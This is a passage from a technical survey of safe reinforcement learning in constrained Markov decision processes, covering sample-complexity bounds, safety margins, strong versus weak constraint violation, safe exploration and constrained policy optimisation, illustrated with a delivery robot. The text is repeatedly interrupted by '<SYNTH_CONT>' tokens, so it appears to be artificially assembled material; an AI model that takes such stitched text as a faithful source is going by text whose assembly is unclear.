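| Acceptable share of short trips | 22.5% to 50% | 22.5% to 25% |
| Collision rate the planner aims for | 1.25% | 0.95% |
| Estimates of the 4% that are good enough | 2.5% to 5.5% | 3.8% to 4.2% |
| Test trips on the short route for 95% confidence | about 660 | about 37,000 |

The strict planner aims below the limit to leave room for error, and it needs about 56 times as many test trips.

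### From an estimated model to a safe policy

Vaswani and colleagues assume that the learner has a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses. Rewards and costs are known and lie between 0 and 1 at each step. The learner draws N next states for each of the SA state-action pairs, where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. It then uses the observed frequencies as its transition probabilities.

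Next, the proof bounds the error e, the difference between a policy's true cost and its cost in the estimated model, Ĵ_c. This error is of order √(H³/N), up to logarithmic factors, where H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon. The bound follows from standard inequalities if the policy is chosen before the learner sees the data. But the learner chooses its policy using the same data, so it may favour one that looks safe only in this sample.

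Vaswani and colleagues deal with this by limiting what the learner can choose. They round the multiplier to a finite grid, and they add a little random noise to the rewards so that every state has a clear best action. Small errors in the model then leave most choices unchanged, and there are few enough candidate policies for one error bound to cover them all.

The learner now replaces the limit d with d − Δ and runs the primal-dual loop on the estimated model. It returns a mixture π̄ of the policies from all updates, drawing one at random for each episode. If the loop stops within ε′ of the tightened limit, then

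$$J_c(\bar\pi)\;\le\;\hat J_c(\bar\pi)+e\;\le\;(d-\Delta)+\varepsilon'+e\;\le\; d\qquad\text{whenever}\quad \Delta\ge e+\varepsilon' .$$

The margin therefore has to cover the estimation error plus any error the loop leaves. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* used such a margin in 2021 to reach zero violation with on the order of 1/ε² samples. The best earlier method needed on the order of 1/ε⁵, which is 1,000 times as many at ε = 0.1.

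### What the margin costs in reward

A tighter limit rules out some good policies. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, bound the loss with a short argument about the Slater constant ζ, the largest margin by which any policy can satisfy the constraint. Take the best feasible policy and, in a share Δ/ζ of episodes, replace it with the policy that has the lowest cost, d − ζ. The expected cost of this mixture is at most

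$$\Big(1-\frac{\Delta}{\zeta}\Big)d+\frac{\Delta}{\zeta}\,(d-\zeta)=d-\Delta ,$$

so it meets the tightened limit. An episode can earn at most H, so the mixture gives up at most ΔH/ζ. The best policy under the tightened limit does at least as well.

For the two routes, ζ is 1 percentage point and the margin is 0.05 percentage points. The robot must take the long route on 5% of the trips where it would otherwise have followed the optimal policy, which lowers its average reward from 0.7 to 0.695.

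To keep the loss below ε in general, the margin can be at most εζ/H. The estimated costs must then be accurate to about εζ/H instead of ε. Estimation error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so making the estimates H/ζ times more precise takes H²/ζ² times as much data.

With relaxed feasibility, the learner loosens the limit by part of ε instead of tightening it. The best feasible policy then remains feasible in the estimated model, which avoids the loss that tightening causes. Loosening also creates slack, which keeps the multiplier at order H/ε or less even if ζ is tiny. A large multiplier means many updates of the primal-dual loop, but these reuse the estimated model and need no new samples.

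The constants can also matter. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) proves a version that works with any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. If f is the larger of that algorithm's error and the error in evaluating policies, a relaxed learner loses at most 4f in reward and exceeds the limit by at most 6f. A strict learner tightens the limit by 4f, never exceeds the true limit, and loses at most 16fH/ζ in reward. With H = 10, ζ = 1 and ε = 1, f must be at most 1/6 for the relaxed learner and at most 1/160 for the strict one. The strict learner therefore needs about 27 times more precision, which takes roughly 700 times the data, whereas H²/ζ² is only 100.

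### Why a narrow feasible region raises the price

Vaswani and colleagues illustrate the role of ζ with a choice between two actions, which we can again picture as routes. The fast route earns 1 and has a collision rate ζ above the limit. The slow route earns 0 and has a collision rate ζ below the limit. The best policy takes each route half the time and earns 0.5.

Now suppose the learner overestimates the collision rate of the slow route by 0.1 percentage points and gets everything else right. With a limit of 1%, the effect depends on how far apart the routes are:

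| Slow route | Fast route | ζ | Share of slow trips after the error | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 56% | 0.44 |
| 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 67% | 0.33 |
| 0.9% | 1.1% | 0.1 points | 100% | 0 |

The slow route's risk is below the limit, so slow trips can offset the excess risk of fast ones. When ζ is small, each slow trip offsets little risk, and a small error in measuring that offset changes the policy a great deal. In the last row, the slow route appears to be exactly at the limit, so the learner's estimates allow no fast trips.

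These learners lose reward, but they all remain safe. By Liu, Yang and Vaswani's theorem, a strict learner meets the true limit once its error f is at most ζ/6, however much reward it loses. Most of the extra data is needed to get close to the best possible reward while staying safe. A designer who can accept a lower reward can use a wider margin and far fewer samples.

For rare harms, however, ζ is always small. Costs are never negative, so no policy can satisfy a limit of d by a margin of more than d. If the robot may collide in at most one episode in 1,000, ζ is at most 0.001, and with a horizon of 10 the factor H²/ζ² is at least 100 million. Relaxed feasibility avoids this factor, but it is useful here only if the tolerance for cost is well below the limit. Vaswani and colleagues point out that this tolerance can differ from the one for reward, but the learner must then estimate costs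 to within that small tolerance.

### Matching upper and lower bounds

Under relaxed feasibility, where the policy may break the constraint slightly, Vaswani and colleagues' algorithm needs on the order of SAH³/ε² samples, ignoring logarithms. This matches the known minimum for ordinary Markov decision processes, so the constraint adds almost nothing to the data required. The best earlier bound for a method that estimates a model was S times larger, and S was 80,000 for the robot on a grid. That bound included the samples needed to estimate every transition probability accurately, but the learner only needs accurate estimates of the rewards and costs of the policies it might choose.

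For strict feasibility, the algorithm needs order SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) samples, and Vaswani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better on every problem. Their proof uses a family of nearly identical problems. In each one, the agent can enter one of many loops that earn reward but fall short of the safety requirement, or take a fallback that earns no reward but exceeds the requirement by ζ. The best policy mixes a loop with the fallback.

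The problems are identical except that one action in one loop may keep the agent there slightly longer than the others do. This changes the loop's reward by only about εζ/H, which an unconstrained learner could ignore. But it also brings the loop closer to meeting the safety requirement, so the agent can use the loop more often, which changes the best achievable reward by about ε. A strict learner therefore has to find the action if it exists, which requires testing all SA pairs to a precision of about εζ/H.

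The lower bound applies to the hardest problems, and many are easier. In the example with two delivery routes, the robot earns a reward of 0.6 on the long route, so it loses little reward by switching to it. With H = 1 and ζ = 0.01, the factor H²/ζ² is 10,000, but the robot needed only about 56 times as many test trips.

### Learning from whole episodes

A real robot cannot ask what would happen if it were in any state it likes. It has to drive there. Liu, Li and Yang proved in February 2026 that the same rates hold for such an online learner, which collects its data by running episodes of H steps from a starting state:

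$$\text{relaxed: }\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{episodes},\qquad \text{strict: }\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\ \text{episodes},$$

again up to constants and logarithms. Their bounds count whole episodes, whereas those of Vaswani and colleagues count single steps. The strict requirement is H²/ζ² times the relaxed one. With H = 10 and ζ = 1, that makes about 100 times as many episodes.

To encourage exploration, the algorithm adds a bonus to the reward of rarely tried actions and subtracts a bonus from their cost. Both bonuses shrink as the robot gathers data. The algorithm re-estimates the model only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, which limits how many different models the proof has to cover.

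Because the cost estimates are deliberately low, the algorithm compensates by tightening the limit by Δ = ζε/(2H). Over K episodes, the total cost above the limit is then at most of order

$$\sqrt{SAH^3K}-K\Delta ,$$

if we leave out the error of the primal-dual loop. The first term grows more slowly than the second, so the total reaches zero once K is about SAH³/Δ². Substituting the value of Δ gives the strict bound.

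The returned policy is a mixture of the policies from all K episodes, and only this mixture is sure to meet the limit. Some of the individual policies may exceed it, including during training.

The rates are more useful for showing how difficulty grows than for planning training. With four actions, the robot on the grid has 320,000 state-action pairs. For episodes of 100 steps, ε = 1 and ζ = 1, the relaxed formula gives 320 billion episodes and the strict one 3,200 trillion, ignoring constant factors. The numbers are this large because the theorem treats every state as unrelated to every other and allows the transition probabilities to differ at each step of an episode.

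### More limits, longer runs and more states

With several limits, the usual form of Slater's condition, as stated in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026), requires one policy that satisfies all of them with some margin. A robot may be able to stay well within its collision limit by driving slowly, or well within its limit on late deliveries by driving fast, but have almost no margin when it must meet both limits at once, which makes ζ small.

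*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends the simulator results to n limits. Its relaxed bound grows in proportion to n and its strict bound in proportion to n³, so going from one limit to four multiplies the strict bound by 64. The cube probably comes from the proof method. In the paper's comparison, the 2021 algorithm with the tightened constraint has a strict bound that grows only in proportion to n, though with an extra factor of H.

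For a robot that runs indefinitely, the designer may care about the average reward and cost per step. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) replaces the horizon with two other quantities: how much the starting state can affect total reward or cost, and how long a policy takes to settle into the states it keeps revisiting. The strict bound is 1/ζ² times the relaxed one, where ζ is the margin per step. This is the same ratio as before in different units, since a margin of 1 over ten steps is 0.1 per step, and 1/0.1² is again 100.

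But their returned policy picks one deterministic policy at random at the start and follows it forever. If the two delivery routes were two such policies, a fleet would meet the 1% limit overall, but a quarter of its robots would take the short route on every trip and collide 4% of the time.

Linear structure removes the dependence on the number of states. Liu, Yang and Vaswani assume that the rewards, costs and transition probabilities are weighted sums of m known features. In their bounds, m² replaces SA, with one additional factor of H in both the relaxed and the strict case. With 50 features and a horizon of 100, m²H is 250,000, not much less than the 320,000 state-action pairs of the robot on the grid. If a moving obstacle raises the number of pairs to 3.2 billion, the linear bound stays the same and is about 13,000 times lower than the bound that depends on SA.

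*Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) lets the algorithm choose the features from a given set of candidates. The algorithm's average error shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of episodes, so halving the error takes 16 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many at a square-root rate. The bound on violations also excludes the exploratory runs used to learn the features, and there are 2H of these runs for every episode it counts.

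### What the theorems assume

Vaswani and colleagues assume that the learner knows the cost function, but they note that estimating it from samples would not change the leading terms of the bounds. If the cost function omits a harm, collecting more data will not correct the omission.

The environment also has to stay the same between data collection and deployment. Suppose the collision rate on the short route is 4% in the simulator but 5% in reality. A planner that aims for an overall rate of 0.95% takes the short route on 23.75% of trips, and the robot collides on 1.19% of all trips, however long the simulation ran. The margin covers sampling error, which shrinks with more data, but not bias in the simulator. A designer who knows that the short route's true rate is at most 5% can aim for 0.8% in the simulator, which keeps the actual overall rate within the limit but lowers the reward to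 0.68.

The simulator results also require samples of every action in every state, including driving at full speed towards a wall. This is harmless in simulation, but a real robot must either take dangerous actions to learn about them or do without the data. Covering every action is easier for a small investor, who can use the same price record to evaluate any portfolio, but that record may not cover every state of the market.

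The strict algorithms use ζ to set the margin and to cap the multiplier. Underestimating ζ makes the learner collect more data than necessary, but overestimating it is worse because the cap may be too low to enforce the limit. Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate ζ to within 20% with on the order of SAH³/ζ² extra samples. The learner estimates the lowest achievable cost, doubles its precision each round, and stops when the estimate's distance to the limit is at least nine times the current error. With H = 10 and ε = 1, this adds about 1% to the strict requirement, up to constants and logarithms. If the safest policy only just meets the limit, ζ is zero and the procedure never stops.

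When there are several constraints, the learner also has to find a policy that satisfies all of them with some margin. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a preliminary phase for this, set up as a two-player game. One player puts more weight on the constraints that are hardest to satisfy, and the other looks for a policy with a low weighted cost. The main algorithm then starts from the safe policy found in this phase and the estimates of its costs.

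## Whether every policy tried during learning is safe

Liu and colleagues bound the number of episodes after which a learner can return a safe policy, but the policies it tries while learning may exceed the cost limit. Exceeding the limit in a simulator harms nobody, so engineers who train there mainly need a guarantee for the policy they deploy. Outside a simulator, a robot can hit someone on its first trip, and a trading program can lose money on its first day. Training only in simulation isn't always possible, because a skill such as the air hockey arm's aim may not carry over to the real machine.

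### How breaches can cancel out

Theorists judge a learner over K episodes partly by its regret, the total reward it gives up compared with the best feasible policy π\*:

$$\text{regret}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi_k)\big),$$

where π_k is the policy for episode k. They add up breaches of the limit in one of two ways:

$$\text{weak violation}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big),\qquad \text{strong violation}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big)_+ .$$

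Weak violation lets episodes that are safer than required offset unsafe ones, while strong violation adds up only the cost above the limit. Suppose the limit is 25 units of cost and a robot alternates between policies with expected costs of 26 and 24. After 1,000 episodes, the weak violation is zero, although half the episodes used an unsafe policy. The strong violation is 500, one unit for each of those episodes.

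The primal-dual loop produces this kind of cancellation. In the earlier example with two delivery routes and a 1% collision limit, the robot took the short route, with a 4% risk, in one update out of four and the collision-free long route in the other three. If each update is one episode, the three episodes that are 1 percentage point below the limit cancel the one that is 3 points above it. The regret cancels too, because the short route earns 3 more than the optimal policy and the long route earns 1 less. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, therefore also use a strong regret, which gives no credit for episodes that earn more than the optimum. One of their examples is automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches can do irreversible harm.

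A bound on strong violation also limits the number of unsafe episodes. If the strong violation is at most 100, then at most 2,000 episodes (100/0.05) can exceed the limit by 0.05 or more. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) uses this argument to show that its learner is approximately safe in most episodes, whereas earlier primal-dual methods could be unsafe in half of them.

In *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, Yu, Wei and Lee (2026) bound both regret and strong violation at order √K over K episodes, even if rewards and costs change arbitrarily between episodes. For 10,000 episodes, that is about 100, ignoring constants, compared with 1,000 at the earlier rate of K^(3/4). Their bound does not require Slater's condition, so it does not worsen when the safest policy barely meets the limit. But they assume that rewards, costs and transition probabilities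 are weighted sums of known features, and that the learner sees the complete reward and cost functions after each episode.

Even a strong violation of zero leaves room for accidents, because J_c is an expected cost.

### Why the first episode requires prior knowledge

Suppose a robot has to choose between two corridors that look the same. In one building the left corridor is safe and the right one always leads to a collision. In another building the reverse is true, and the robot does not know which building it is in. If it goes left with probability p, its collision probability is 1 − p in the first building and p in the second. One of these is at least 50%, so no algorithm can guarantee a collision probability of at most 1% on the first trip in both buildings. After one trip the robot knows which corridor is safe, but it may already have crashed. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based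 Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call safety without prior knowledge "generally ill-posed".

When the environments differ only slightly, the uncertainty lasts much longer. Distinguishing two costs that differ by κ takes on the order of 1/κ² episodes, so in K episodes a learner cannot reliably detect a difference of about 1/√K. An error of that size in every episode adds up to √K. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) proves this using two problems with four states and two actions. The best probability of choosing one of the actions is 4/9 in the first problem and slightly lower in the second. Any learner must have regret or violation of order H√K in at least one of them, where H is the number of steps per episode.

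*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) proves a related trade-off using problems with one state, two actions and random costs. If a learner's violation grows more slowly than √K in one problem, its regret in a nearly identical problem must be at least of order √K/ζ, where ζ is the Slater constant. Prior knowledge can therefore prevent violations, but the learner still loses reward by being cautious.

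### Exploring from a safe policy

Prior knowledge is usually a policy that meets the limit with some margin. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* suggests a rule-based driving controller with strict speed limits. An investor can use a policy of holding cash.

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) separates two cases. A learner given a safe policy and its cost can avoid violation altogether, with high probability. If it is known only that a safe policy exists, the learner can keep its total violation below a constant. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* adds a case in between, where the learner is given the policy but not its cost. The learner can then run the policy to estimate the cost and still avoid violation.

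Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, describe how a learner can explore from such a starting point. It keeps a low and a high estimate of every cost. It uses the low, optimistic estimate to choose a candidate policy, so that it never rules out the true optimum by mistake. It then uses the high, pessimistic estimate to decide how often to run the candidate. If the candidate's pessimistic cost w is above the limit d, and the safe policy costs at most β, the learner runs the safe policy with probability

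$$q=\frac{w-d}{w-\beta},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad q\beta+(1-q)\,w=d .$$

For the two delivery routes, suppose the robot knows that the long one is free of collisions. As it learns about the short one, the rule works as follows:

| Estimated collision rate of short route | Candidate's share of short trips | Candidate's pessimistic collision rate | Episodes that run the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
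| 0% to 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| 2% to 10% | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| 3.8% to 4.2% | 26% | 1.1% | 90% |

The robot can try the short route from the start, but only on one trip in a hundred. As its estimates improve, its behaviour approaches the optimal policy.

The guarantee covers the average over the random choice of policy, not each trip. In the second row, the candidate's true collision rate is 2%, twice the limit.

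### What caution costs in reward

The safe policy's margin, ζ₀ = d − β, determines how fast the learner can explore. In the second row of the table, the margin is 1 percentage point and the candidate runs in 20% of episodes. If the margin were 0.1 points and the pessimistic estimate for the candidate stayed the same, the candidate would run in only 2.4% of episodes.

Zuo and Stradi bound the resulting loss by rearranging the mixing rule. If e = w − d is the candidate's apparent excess cost, then

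$$q\,\zeta_0=(1-q)\,e,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q\le\frac{(1-q)\,e}{\zeta_0}.$$

Each run of the candidate provides data that reduces e, so the sum of (1 − q)e over all episodes is only of order √K. The regret from using the safe policy is therefore of order √K/ζ₀. An earlier analysis of the same algorithm gave √K/ζ₀² for margins below 1.

Their new algorithm does better by first looking for a policy with a larger margin, while staying safe, and then exploring from there. It finds a policy whose margin is at least half the largest possible one, ζ, within about 1/(ζ₀ζ) episodes. A rough count explains this number. Measuring a candidate's cost to within ζ takes about 1/ζ² runs. Until then its pessimistic cost is about ζ above the limit, so the learner can run it in only about ζ₀/ζ of episodes. Dividing the first number by the second gives 1/(ζ₀ζ). The total regret is then of order

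$$\frac{\sqrt K}{\zeta}+\frac{1}{\zeta_0\,\zeta},$$

and Zuo and Stradi prove that no safe algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. Suppose that ζ₀ is 0.01, ζ is 0.5 and the learner trains for a million episodes. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the size of the problem, √K/ζ₀ is 100,000, while the new bound is 2,200.

When learning starts without a known safe policy, the total violation can be large even if it is bounded by a constant. For one earlier algorithm in Zuo and Stradi's comparison, the constant grows as 1/ζ⁴, which is 10,000 at ζ = 0.1.

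### Safe learning on a real race car

The mixing rule uses one policy for a whole episode. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner switch to its safe policy during an episode. Before each action, the learner adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if it takes the action and then hands over to the safe policy. With a limit of 25, a cost so far of 10 and an estimate of 16, the total of 26 exceeds the limit, so the safe policy takes over at once. This resembles an action filter, except that the learner has to estimate the dynamics from data.

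The learner trains in its own model of the environment, where an episode ends as soon as the safe policy would take over. The learner then receives a low estimate of the reward the safe policy would still have earned, so it benefits from avoiding the takeover only if it can safely earn more. A bonus for visiting uncertain states rewards it for collecting data that will make later takeovers rarer.

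Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learner keeps expected cost within the limit in every episode and its regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The proof requires Gaussian noise, smooth dynamics from a known class of functions, and an initial policy that is safe under every model the learner considers plausible.

Wendl and colleagues also trained a remote-controlled car to reach a goal behind three tyres, making 60 decisions per second and starting from a policy trained in a simulator. Training on the real car roughly doubled the reward, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout. However, the published curves are averages over five runs, so an individual run may have exceeded the limit. In simulation, they compared the method with three others on five tasks where the dynamics differed from those used to train the initial policy. It was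 the only one that stayed within the limit on all five.

Vignola and colleagues draw a set of plausible models at random and require each new policy to meet a slightly tightened limit in all of them. They also require it to visit sufficiently uncertain states, and stop training when no safe policy can do so. In five runs each on simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, their method never broke the limit, while a version that checked only the average model broke it on both. In three runs on a real race car, checking only the average estimate again led to higher costs during training.

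The number of models the proof requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If each variable adds 3 to the exponent, four variables require about 490,000 models for 95% confidence. The race car's 45 inputs would require about 10⁵⁹, far more than the experiment used.

Safe learning can also miss the best policy. Vignola and colleagues guarantee a nearly optimal result only among policies that the learner can reach from its initial safe ones through safe, gradual changes. A better policy may lie beyond a range of unsafe ones. The mixing rule avoids this problem because it can run an unfamiliar policy in a small share of episodes. However, Vignola and colleagues analyze only deterministic policies.

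### Why the last policy may be unsafe

An engineer who trains in simulation can ignore breaches during training but still has to pick a policy to deploy. The usual theorems for primal-dual methods cover a mixture of the policies from all updates. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that using the mixture requires storing every policy, and that a single policy drawn from it may greatly exceed the limit. Engineers therefore tend to deploy the last policy, which the theorems do not cover.

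In the example with two delivery routes, the last policy takes the short route on every trip or on none. The routes score equally only when the multiplier is 100, and every mixture of them then has that same score, so nothing leads the learner to the right mixture.

Regularisation removes the tie. The learner receives an additional reward for randomness, equal to τ times the entropy of its policy. For the two routes, the best share of short trips at multiplier λ is then

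$$p=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-(4-0.04\lambda)/\tau\big)},$$

which changes smoothly with λ instead of jumping from 1 to 0. With τ = 0.5 and the same starting price and step size as before, the loop settles down:

| Update | Collision rate, ordinary loop | Collision rate, with entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 0% | 1.5% |
| 6 | 0% | 1.1% |
| 7 | 0% | 1.05% |
| 8 | 4% | 1.02% |

The multiplier approaches 114, and at that value the only optimal policy takes the short route 25% of the time. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses loops of this kind. If the loop solves the regularised problem accurately before each change of the multiplier, it needs on the order of 1/ε² policy-gradient evaluations to bring the final policy within ε of the optimum and of the limit. Taking only one policy step per change is much simpler, but the number rises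 to the order of 1/ε^3.5, provided the loop starts from a good policy. Unlike most earlier results, these do not require that an episode can start in every state, a condition that would be unrealistic for a warehouse robot.

### Margins that shrink during training

In the table above, the loop with entropy approaches the limit from the unsafe side, so every update adds to the strong violation. Many methods also add (τ/2)λ² to the Lagrangian to steady the multiplier, which makes a small breach permanent. When the multiplier is positive and stops changing, the cost exceeds the limit by τλ. Even a weight of 0.00001 on this term leaves the robot with a collision rate of 1.11%.

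Zuo and colleagues cover such errors with a safety margin that shrinks during training. If the learner only has to control weak violation, large margins in some episodes can make up for breaches in others. For strong violation, the margin must exceed the error in nearly every episode, so it can't shrink faster than the error. Zuo and colleagues find that the error falls roughly as t^(−1/6), where t is the number of episodes so far, and they shrink the margin at the same rate, with a large enough constant factor. Strong violation then stays nearly constant. The margins reduce reward, and their sum gives a strong regret of order K^(5/6). Over a million episodes that is about 100,000, compared with 1,000 at the rate √K. With settings chosen for a target accuracy ε, the final policy also meets the limit exactly.

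A "nearly constant" bound can still allow a great deal of harm, because the proof permits breaches during an initial phase whose length grows with the ninth power of the number of steps per episode. With five steps, and the other constants set to 1, this phase lasts about 20 million episodes.

Zuo and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated problems with 20 states, five actions, five steps and one constraint, averaging over five runs. It kept violations near zero while two other primal-dual methods oscillated, but it had slightly more regret than the better of the two. Without the regularisation, it oscillated too. Their theorem does not cover these runs, because they had multiplied the margin by 0.00001 after finding the theoretical value too cautious.

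### A penalty that disappears at the limit

An augmented Lagrangian avoids the bias of regularisation. It adds a quadratic penalty for deviating from the limit, which near the limit gives

$$J_r(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)-\frac{\beta}{2}\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)^2 ,$$

where β now sets the strength of the penalty. At a multiplier of 100, the first two terms add up to 7 for every mixture of the two routes. The third term is zero only when the collision rate is exactly 1%, so taking the short route on 25% of trips becomes the only best policy. If a policy is safe by a wide margin, the method stops penalising the difference.

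The penalty depends on the policy's total expected cost, so the reward for an action changes whenever the policy does, which makes each policy step harder than an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Lu and colleagues' method takes on the order of 1/ε² multiplier updates but 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations. On a small grid world with a cliff, their final policy converged smoothly, while an ordinary primal-dual method oscillated.

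### What the 2026 bounds cover

These results assume that the learner can already evaluate its policies. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* includes the exploration needed to evaluate them. With finitely many states, it reduces the number of episodes needed to reach an error of ε from order 1/ε¹⁴ to order 1/ε⁶. Making the error ten times smaller takes a million times as many episodes instead of 100 trillion times. In its experiment of 15,000 updates on a small problem, regularisation greatly reduced the oscillations, but the policies used during training could still break the limit.

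In the table, ε is the allowed error, and the bounds leave out logarithms and the size of the problem.

| Work | What the safety guarantee covers | Bound | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Average of all policies | 1/(ε²ζ²) episodes for zero violation | Finite states, Slater's condition |
| Zuo and Stradi | Every episode | Regret √K/ζ + 1/(ζ₀ζ) | Finite states, known safe policy and bound on its cost |
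| *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* | Every episode and the returned policy | Error 1/√K | Finite states, known safe policy and its cost |
| Wendl and colleagues | Every episode | Regret grows more slowly than K | Known safe policy, smooth dynamics, Gaussian noise |
| Vignola and colleagues | Every episode and the final policy | Within ε of the best reachable policy | Safe initial policies, smooth dynamics, Gaussian noise |
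| Yu and colleagues | Total of all breaches | √K | Known features, full feedback after each episode |
| Zuo and colleagues | Total of all breaches; final policy | Nearly constant; 1/ε⁴ updates | Finite states, Slater's condition |
| *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* | Final policy, to within ε | 1/ε⁶ episodes | Finite states for this rate, Slater's condition |
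| Lu and colleagues, regularised loop | Final policy, to within ε | 1/ε^3.5 gradient evaluations | Finite states, good initial policy |
| Lu and colleagues, augmented Lagrangian | Final policy, to within ε | 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations | Finite states, any state can be a starting state |

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* averages the occupancy measures of its safe policies to produce a single safe policy instead of a mixture. The learner can explore before anyone has decided how to weight the different rewards, then compute a safe policy for any weighting without returning to the real environment.

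## Whether the guarantees hold for neural-network policies

Most of the bounds on safe learning assume finitely many states, so the learner can set its action probabilities in each state separately. A robot with cameras and joint sensors almost never encounters the same state twice. Its policy is usually a neural network, which calculates action probabilities from the sensor readings using adjustable weights θ. Each weight affects the robot's behaviour in many states. The network may be unable to represent the best feasible policy, and even if it can, training may not find the right weights.

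### What a good approximation loses

Paternain and colleagues, who proved that the duality gap is zero for unrestricted policies, also bounded the loss from using a network. They assume that for every policy π, some choice of weights gives nearly the same action probabilities in every state:

$$\max_s\sum_a\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big|\le\varepsilon .$$

Small errors could still add up, because one wrong action can take the robot to places the original policy never visits. A lemma limits this accumulation. The occupancy measures of the two policies satisfy

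$$\sum_{s,a}\big|\nu(s,a)-\nu_\theta(s,a)\big|\le\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

and at γ = 0.99 the right side is 100ε.

Suppose a robot works beside a ledge. The ideal policy never steps off, but the closest policy the network can represent steps off with probability 0.0005 at each step. The probabilities of stepping off and of staying each differ by 0.0005, so ε is 0.001 and the lemma's bound on the difference between the two occupancy measures is 0.1. Each occupancy measure sums to 1, so at most 5% of the robot's discounted time can move elsewhere. If the robot cannot climb back, it spends 4.7% of its discounted time below the ledge, which is close to that limit. For ε of 0.02 or more, the bound is uninformative because two occupancy measures can never differ by more than 2.

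Paternain and colleagues then bound how far the value of the priced problem can fall below the best feasible reward. Measured per step, as (1 − γ)J, the loss is at most

$$\big(B_r+\lambda_\varepsilon B_c\big)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where B_r and B_c are the largest possible sizes of the reward and the cost at one step, and λ_ε is the multiplier for a slightly tightened limit. The paper states this bound for the total reward, which is 1/(1 − γ) times larger, without enlarging the bound to match. The ledge is a counterexample to that version. If the robot earns 1 for each step on the ledge and the cost limit has no effect, its total reward falls from 100 to about 95.3, while the published formula allows a loss of only 0.1.

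The multiplier matters more than the missing factor when the safest policy barely meets the limit. With rewards and costs of at most 1, a multiplier of 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound allows a loss of 10 per step, which is more than any policy can earn. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.01 per step would require an ε of about 0.000001.

In principle, a larger network can make ε as small as the designer likes, but Paternain and colleagues concede that the networks in common use output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. Suppose the best policy for getting around a pillar is to swerve sharply left a quarter of the time and sharply right otherwise. A network that outputs a bell curve cannot represent this policy, however many layers it has. Paternain and colleagues also tested a crude policy on their grid with two bridges, forcing the agent to behave identically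 within each group of neighbouring cells. The duality gap grew with the size of the groups, and with the largest groups the agent never learned to reach the goal.

The theorem also leaves open whether training finds good weights. Paternain and colleagues assume that, for every multiplier, the reinforcement learning algorithm comes within a fixed distance of the highest possible Lagrangian value. They justify this assumption by noting that such algorithms perform well in practice, but they do not prove it. Even an algorithm that maximised the Lagrangian exactly might return an unsafe policy, because an unsafe policy can also maximise the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier, as in the example with two delivery routes.

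### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to keep every policy close to the limit during training, whatever the network. Their algorithm, CPO, starts from an exact formula for the difference in cost between a new policy π′ and the current policy π:

$$J_c(\pi')-J_c(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi',\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_c^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

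The cost advantage A_c is the extra cost the agent expects if it takes action a now and then follows π, compared with following π from the start. The formula averages over states that the new policy would visit, but the learner has data only from the current policy, so CPO averages over the current policy's states instead. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which builds on CPO, notes that the resulting surrogate has the right value and gradient at the current policy, so it is accurate for small policy changes.

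At each update, CPO runs the current policy π_k, estimates its cost and the advantages, and looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[A_r^{\pi_k}\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbb{E}\big[A_c^{\pi_k}\big]\le d,\qquad \overline{D}(\pi,\pi_k)\le\rho .$$

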